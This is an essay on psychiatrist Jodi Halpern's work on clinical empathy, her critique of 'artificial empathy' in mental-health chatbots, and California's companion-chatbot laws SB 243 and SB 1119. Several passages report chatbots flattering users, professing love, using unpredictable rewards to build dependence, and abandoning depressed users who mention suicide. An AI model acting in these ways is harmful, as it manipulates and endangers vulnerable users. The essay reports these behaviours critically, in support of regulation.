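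The Berkeley center opened in 2022 with the computer scientist Stuart Russell as its first director. According to ActuIA, an AI news site, Halpern co-founded it with the physicist Saul Perlmutter, the moral philosopher Jay Wallace and Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Halpern also brought the Berkeley Group's work into the center's fellowship program. She was promoted to co-director alongside Russell, apparently on May 24, 2024, judging by the news list on the Kavli Foundation's *Ethics, Science, and the Public*. Thermal Speakers still lists her as co-director, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stuart Russell* still lists him as director, and there was no sign by December 2026 that either had left.

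The fellowship is the center's main program. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from the sciences and humanities continue their own research while they learn about one another's fields. The center announced its first fellows in June 2023. Tomatz and Bhaya-Grossman (2025), whose fields are plant biology and neuroscience, joined in the fall of 2024 and describe the fellowship in *Interdisciplinary teamwork makes the scientific dream work*. Each week they met for a couple of hours with about ten other researchers, including law and philosophy students, to discuss questions such as how governments should regulate AI. After an exploratory first semester, the fellows began to develop projects.

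They had expected to work on the ethics of their own fields, but after the federal government cut science funding, they decided to study how funding priorities affect science and what happens when private donors replace public money. They say the discussions also persuaded them that giving people more information rarely changes their minds, and that scientists should ask about people's values and listen to the answers. They don't credit Halpern with this view, but it is close to what she tells doctors.

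Evidence that the fellowship changes how scientists work is still anecdotal. Tomatz and Bhaya-Grossman are sincere witnesses, but they chose to apply, and in December 2025 they were only beginning their research. Smith said that even coffee hours for philosophers and scientists have had an impact, and that one former fellow, Narayan Sankaran, now teaches at the University of San Francisco. People often say that science would be better if scientists understood the public's ethical views, she said, "but we don't know what better means." She expected the foundation to need two to five years to get a sense of what its ethics projects had achieved, and planned to look at the research questions scientists ask afterward and the students' and postdocs' later careers.

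## Artificial empathy: how Halpern came to study AI and what she argues

Halpern had criticized emotionally detached doctors since the early 1990s. A chatbot that writes kind replies to a frightened patient is an extreme version of such a doctor, because it can produce the right words without feeling anything. She calls machine output that sounds or looks empathic "artificial empathy".

In an August 2024 interview on the mental health podcast Depresh Mode, Halpern said that people in AI had sought her out, and that people from around the world had been contacting her about the subject for more than seven years. She also recalled discussing it at Davos in about 2017, on a panel with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. She had brought up ELIZA, a simple MIT program from the 1960s that mostly typed people's own words back to them but that some of them found helpful.

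Her publications on the subject start a little later. In 2020 she and four co-authors published a paper on artificial companions for older adults with cognitive impairment, and in 2021 she co-wrote two papers on empathy and AI in health care. All three came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which is evidence, apart from her own recollections, that she came to the subject early. In the 2024 interview she said she was writing a book about it, *Engineering Empathy*.

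### "Impossible, immoral, or both"

She made her most ambitious argument about AI with two philosophers at San Francisco State University. *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) argues that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both". They called the obstacles "in principle" because they thought no improvement in design, data or computing power could remove them. They limited the claim to patient care and expected AI to be very useful in diagnosis and research.

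They began with Halpern's account of clinical empathy, in which the clinician's own emotions guide the imagination. They contrasted this with cognitive empathy, the ability to recognize correctly what someone feels. They thought AI might become quite good at cognitive empathy. Psychopathic patients are often good at it too, and can use it to manipulate people. They argued that a machine with only cognitive empathy would carry a similar risk.

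Next they claimed that the emotional kind of empathy does medical work, and they gave three examples:

- Patients tell more of their story to doctors who seem to register their worry, a point Halpern had made before.
- Patients fail to follow about half of medical recommendations. Trust in the doctor is the best predictor of whether they will, and patients trust doctors who seem genuinely worried about worrying things.
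- Cancer patients who feel that their doctor empathized while giving the diagnosis cope better afterward and look for treatment and support more actively.

The third premise is that AI can't empathize in this way, and here Montemayor and colleagues relied on Ludwig Wittgenstein. A person who says "my head aches" is expressing pain, not reporting a conclusion drawn from evidence. Nobody works out that they are sad by noticing that their head is hanging. People keep no record of their own inner states to match against someone else's expression, so they understand one another by being moved to imagine what the other person feels. According to the paper, AI can only do the matching.

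This is the weakest part of the argument. Wittgenstein's point is about how human beings come to understand each other, and a system might come to understand them in another way. The paper also asserts, without much support, that AI will never be capable of more than inference from rules and stored cases.

Halpern and her coauthors anticipated a more practical objection, that it might be enough for a machine to have "empathy*", their label for a substitute that isn't felt but has the same results. They replied that a machine has no intention to help, so it picks out what matters to a patient only by accident. But a pocket calculator has no intention of adding correctly, and nobody thinks its answers are lucky. Chatbots are much less reliable than calculators, but researchers have to test them to find out how reliable they are, and an argument in principle was supposed to make such tests unnecessary.

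### Does the machine have to feel anything?

Montemayor and colleagues denied that their argument relies on machines' lack of consciousness, though parts of the paper read as if it does. Responding to the objection that it is too quick to conclude that machines can't empathize because they don't feel, they wrote that the person who receives empathy needs to feel something, but the person who gives it needs no particular inner experience. The giver needs to be an emotional being whose attention follows the other person's shifts of mood. They added in a note that their argument would also apply to future "conscious" machines built from something other than living tissue, since these would still lack the social and emotional motivation behind empathic attention.

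That concession is a problem for the rest of the paper, because all three medical benefits depend on what the patient perceives. If patients open up because they sense a doctor's concern, they might open up just as much to a convincing imitation, and the authors accepted that better outcomes require the patient to *feel* empathized with. Halpern's earlier work on doctors had the same gap, but it hardly mattered in practice, since feeling concern is probably the easiest way to show it. Chatbots can show concern without feeling it, so the gap now matters a good deal.

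In 2024 Halpern sounded less certain than in the paper. Asked whether her idea of empathy could ever apply to AI, she told Depresh Mode, "I never say never for things that are developing". She said that no current AI meets the conditions for human empathy, because it would need sentience or consciousness and the ability to feel emotions itself. This is consistent with the paper if consciousness is necessary but not sufficient for empathy. The more natural reading is that she now sees the obstacle as a limit of current systems, which is easier to defend, though a remark in an interview doesn't amount to a retraction.

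### Why a good imitation might still be wrong

The paper's ethical argument doesn't depend on any of this. Montemayor and colleagues called simulated empathy "the opposite of empathy" because it triggers responses that people evolved for dealing with someone who is actually attuned to them. Their clearest example is a person with dementia who believes that a machine cares. Halpern had already discussed robot pets, which seem to make some older people with dementia less lonely. She concluded that when the benefit depends on deceiving them, carers should look for an alternative, such as supervised visits with real animals.

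Most people who confide in a chatbot know what it is, so the charge of deception is much weaker. Halpern and her co-authors accepted that these people might benefit from a program that reflects their emotions back to them, but objected to calling this empathy. Health systems are under pressure to pay for fewer hours of human care, and if people get used to the label, they may stop expecting a human to respond when they suffer.

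This worry about money and expectations is more persuasive than the argument from Wittgenstein, and it would hold even if machines could empathize perfectly well. But it is a prediction, and the paper offers no evidence that labels have this effect. Halpern developed the worry in 2024, when she told Depresh Mode that some companies were giving mental health chatbots to schools for free. A teenager with social anxiety finds a chatbot easier to talk to than other teenagers, so he may never get through the awkwardness of learning to talk to them and may remain the company's customer for life.

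To show how isolated young people already are, she cited a 2022 Harvard study in which 61% of adolescents and young adults suffered from extreme loneliness. The figure appears to come from a Harvard survey of October 2020, which found "serious loneliness" in 61% of people aged 18 to 25. If so, it excludes adolescents and dates from the first year of the pandemic, when many young adults were cut off from their friends. That makes it weak evidence of how lonely teenagers were in 2024, and it doesn't establish that time online caused the loneliness.

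### The case for artificial empathy

*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a plan for a review of the research, replies directly to arguments like Halpern's. It argues that saying AI can't be empathic because it can't feel holds AI to a stricter standard than health care usually applies to people. Health care mostly defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, and AI could plausibly do both.

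This is a fair description of the field, but it won't persuade Halpern, who has argued since at least 2003 that medicine adopted the wrong definition of empathy. She could say that the reply shows the consequence of that definition, because if empathy is only recognition and communication, nobody has grounds to insist on a human being. The same source reports evidence that people can perceive AI as more empathic than health care practitioners, at least in text. That is harder for her to answer, because the benefits she claims for empathy depend on patients' perceptions.

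The psychologist Michael Inzlicht and several colleagues have argued that AI's expressions of empathy could improve people's lives, partly because AI can express empathy without some human biases. One of those colleagues was Paul Bloom, whose criticisms of empathy Halpern had answered years before. Halpern never fully answered the charge that doctors feel more for patients who resemble them, so AI would have a real advantage here if the claim holds up. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a review of 101 articles, cites one group who similarly noted that not all professionals are good at picking up what is hard to pin down in a patient, and that AI could make care less variable. The review also found that 29 of the articles raised empathy or the lack of a human presence, so Halpern's concern is common in the field.

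People may also care where empathy comes from, as well as how good it sounds. Researchers at Penn State found that people rated empathic replies from AI more highly than those from humans, yet tended to choose a human when asked whose empathy they wanted to receive. This fits Halpern's view that people want, in part, for someone else to pay attention to them and worry about them, but it doesn't show that the human reply is better for them. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* predicts that AI may soon match people at recognizing emotions, but that listeners probably won't experience its expressions of shared feeling in the same way, because it doesn't share their feelings.

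Michigan Public's *With therapy hard to get, people lean on AI for mental health* (2025), an NPR report, mentions a single randomized trial of an AI therapy chatbot, which was successful. This was presumably the 2025 trial of Dartmouth College's chatbot, Therabot. The researchers compared it with a waiting list, so they could show that it was better than nothing for a few weeks, but not that it was as good as a therapist. Halpern had told Depresh Mode that there was "no reason to think" AI wouldn't make some people feel better in some ways, and that it was already doing so. Her doubts were about the long term and about what people would lose if chatbots replaced human care, and a short trial can't address either.

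### What she accepts

Halpern is more favorable to AI than the 2021 paper might suggest. She wants health systems to use it for medical records, because doctors spend about two and a half hours every evening catching up on them and look at the screen instead of the patient during appointments. By her figures, 70% of people who visit a primary care doctor have a mental health need that usually goes unmet. If AI did the paperwork, doctors would have more time for the curiosity she recommends.

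She has also long suggested that people think of mental health chatbots as "smart journals". Journaling has proven benefits, and a program that asks questions and restates a person's thoughts more clearly might add to those benefits. The idea appears in the 2021 paper, and she told Depresh Mode that the companies should market their products this way.

Halpern distinguishes between two kinds of therapy. One, cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), is structured and has specific goals. Patients learn to notice distorted thoughts and to face what they fear in small steps, and they do much of the work alone between sessions. When Halpern was training in psychiatry, her patients did this homework with pen and paper. She told Michigan Public that a chatbot could help someone with social anxiety practice talking to a barista before trying harder conversations, provided the chatbot had strict safeguards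 and a human therapist coordinated the treatment.

In psychodynamic therapy, the relationship is a large part of the treatment. Patients come to feel toward the therapist as they have felt toward important people in their lives, which therapists call transference, and patient and therapist work out together what those feelings mean. The patient may become quite dependent on the therapist for a time, and therapists have training and professional duties for handling this. Chatbots, Halpern said, are "products, not professionals." One that says "I love you" can cause the same attachment with nobody responsible for what happens next.

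*Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change* divides the work between chatbots and therapists in much the same way. It describes chatbots as mainly useful for coping, practicing skills and short-term relief, often between sessions with a therapist, and warns against presenting them as substitutes for psychotherapy.

But many people who turn to chatbots don't have a therapist, so they can't use them between sessions. Michigan Public reports on Kristen Johansson, whose therapist of five years stopped taking insurance. Her cost per session went from $30 to $275, and she couldn't find anyone else. She now talks to ChatGPT every day, for $20 a month, and says it comforts her when she wakes from bad dreams. She turned to the chatbot because she lost her therapist, so she can't meet Halpern's condition that a therapist coordinate the treatment.

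Halpern had considered people in this position. *AI chatbots cannot replace human interactions in the pursuit of more inclusive mental healthcare* (Brown and Halpern, 2021) started from those who "fall through the gaps" of mental health care and from the hope that chatbots would reach them cheaply. The title makes clear that Brown and Halpern didn't think a machine was an adequate form of inclusion. Offering people more than a chatbot is a reasonable goal for a health system, but it is less help to Johansson, who for now is choosing between a chatbot and nothing.

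### Three proposals for regulation

In an interview with Depresh Mode, Halpern named three rules she wanted. One was that regulators should control how companies describe their chatbots. A mental health company had described its product on its website as "powered by empathy", and she said it took the phrase down after she criticized it in the *Washington Post*. Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, go further and tell users they care about or love them, which she considers false advertising.

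She thought the most important proposal was to ban irregular rewards. Slot machines pay out unpredictably, which keeps people playing, and she said Instagram uses the same technique when it saves up "likes" and delivers them in bunches. In her view, being listened to and praised is already somewhat addictive, so companies shouldn't be allowed to add a reward schedule designed to make it more so.

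She also wanted to keep schoolchildren away from chatbots that imitate an empathic relationship. She thought schools should pay for human therapists, perhaps with a smart journal as a supplement between sessions.

She also said in that interview that, when she had last looked a few months earlier, some companion chatbots would draw depressed users into an intimate relationship and then break it off if they mentioned suicidal thoughts. The companies gave out helpline numbers "that we can all get from Googling for one second", but didn't put the user in touch with anyone. She compared this to a psychiatrist who wins a patient's trust and then throws the patient out of the office at the first mention of suicide. She didn't know whether it led to more suicide attempts, and said that finding out was a public health emergency.

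### California's companion chatbot law

In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, State Senator Steve Padilla's bill on companion chatbots. Halpern had a part in it, but it is unclear how large. Michigan Public reported that she had advised the California Senate on regulating chatbots. *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Padilla's office, quotes her at length, but the only person it describes as testifying is Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after forming a relationship with a chatbot.

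In her statement, Halpern said she "could not be more relieved" and called SB 243 the first law in the country to set some guardrails. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* reports that New York also had a law on companion chatbots and describes California's as the first with protections specifically for minors.

The law applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), which reproduces the text, shows what their operators must do:

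- They must tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would be misled.
- They must have a procedure to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.
- If they know a user is a minor, they must disclose that it is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps against sexually explicit material.
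- From July 2027 they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, including how many crisis referrals they have made.

People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

Halpern's most important proposal was in the bill for most of the legislative process but isn't in the final law. The version analyzed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) in April required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent rewards "at unpredictable intervals" and to stop chatbots from encouraging more use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that this restricted speech and doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify limiting what all users, including adults, could experience. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) reports that amendments in the Assembly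 significantly narrowed the bill and also removed audits by outside parties. The American Academy of Pediatrics' California branch and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, supported the bill in April but were not on the list of supporters in September.

The law also has no rules on chatbots in schools or on advertising claims like "powered by empathy", although its duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine partly meets what Halpern wanted. Operators can meet the suicide referral requirement by showing a hotline number, which is close to what she had called inadequate a year earlier. She did call the law a "first step".

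Her statement argued for regulation more strongly than her evidence supported. She said there was "solid evidence" that social media addiction had raised the suicide risk among minors, and that companion chatbots appear to be at least as addictive. Even if she is right about social media, extending that finding to chatbots is an argument by analogy. Individual deaths like Setzer's show that chatbots can fail terribly, but not how often they fail or whether they raise the suicide rate. The annual reports may eventually help, though a count of referrals won't show what happened to the people referred.

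California went further in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, as part of a group of bills (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

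Several of those protections resemble what Halpern had asked for. According to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*, operators must take reasonable measures against excessive flattery and emotionally manipulative replies that encourage children to rely on the chatbot and withdraw from family and friends. Notifications are off by default, and time limits apply unless a parent changes them. The law also requires independent audits, which the Assembly had cut from SB 243. It restricts targeted advertising to children during chats, but this restriction doesn't cover how companies advertise the chatbots themselves. Padilla's office quotes Raine's parents and the three legislators who wrote the bill, but not Halpern, and there is no sign that she worked on the bill.
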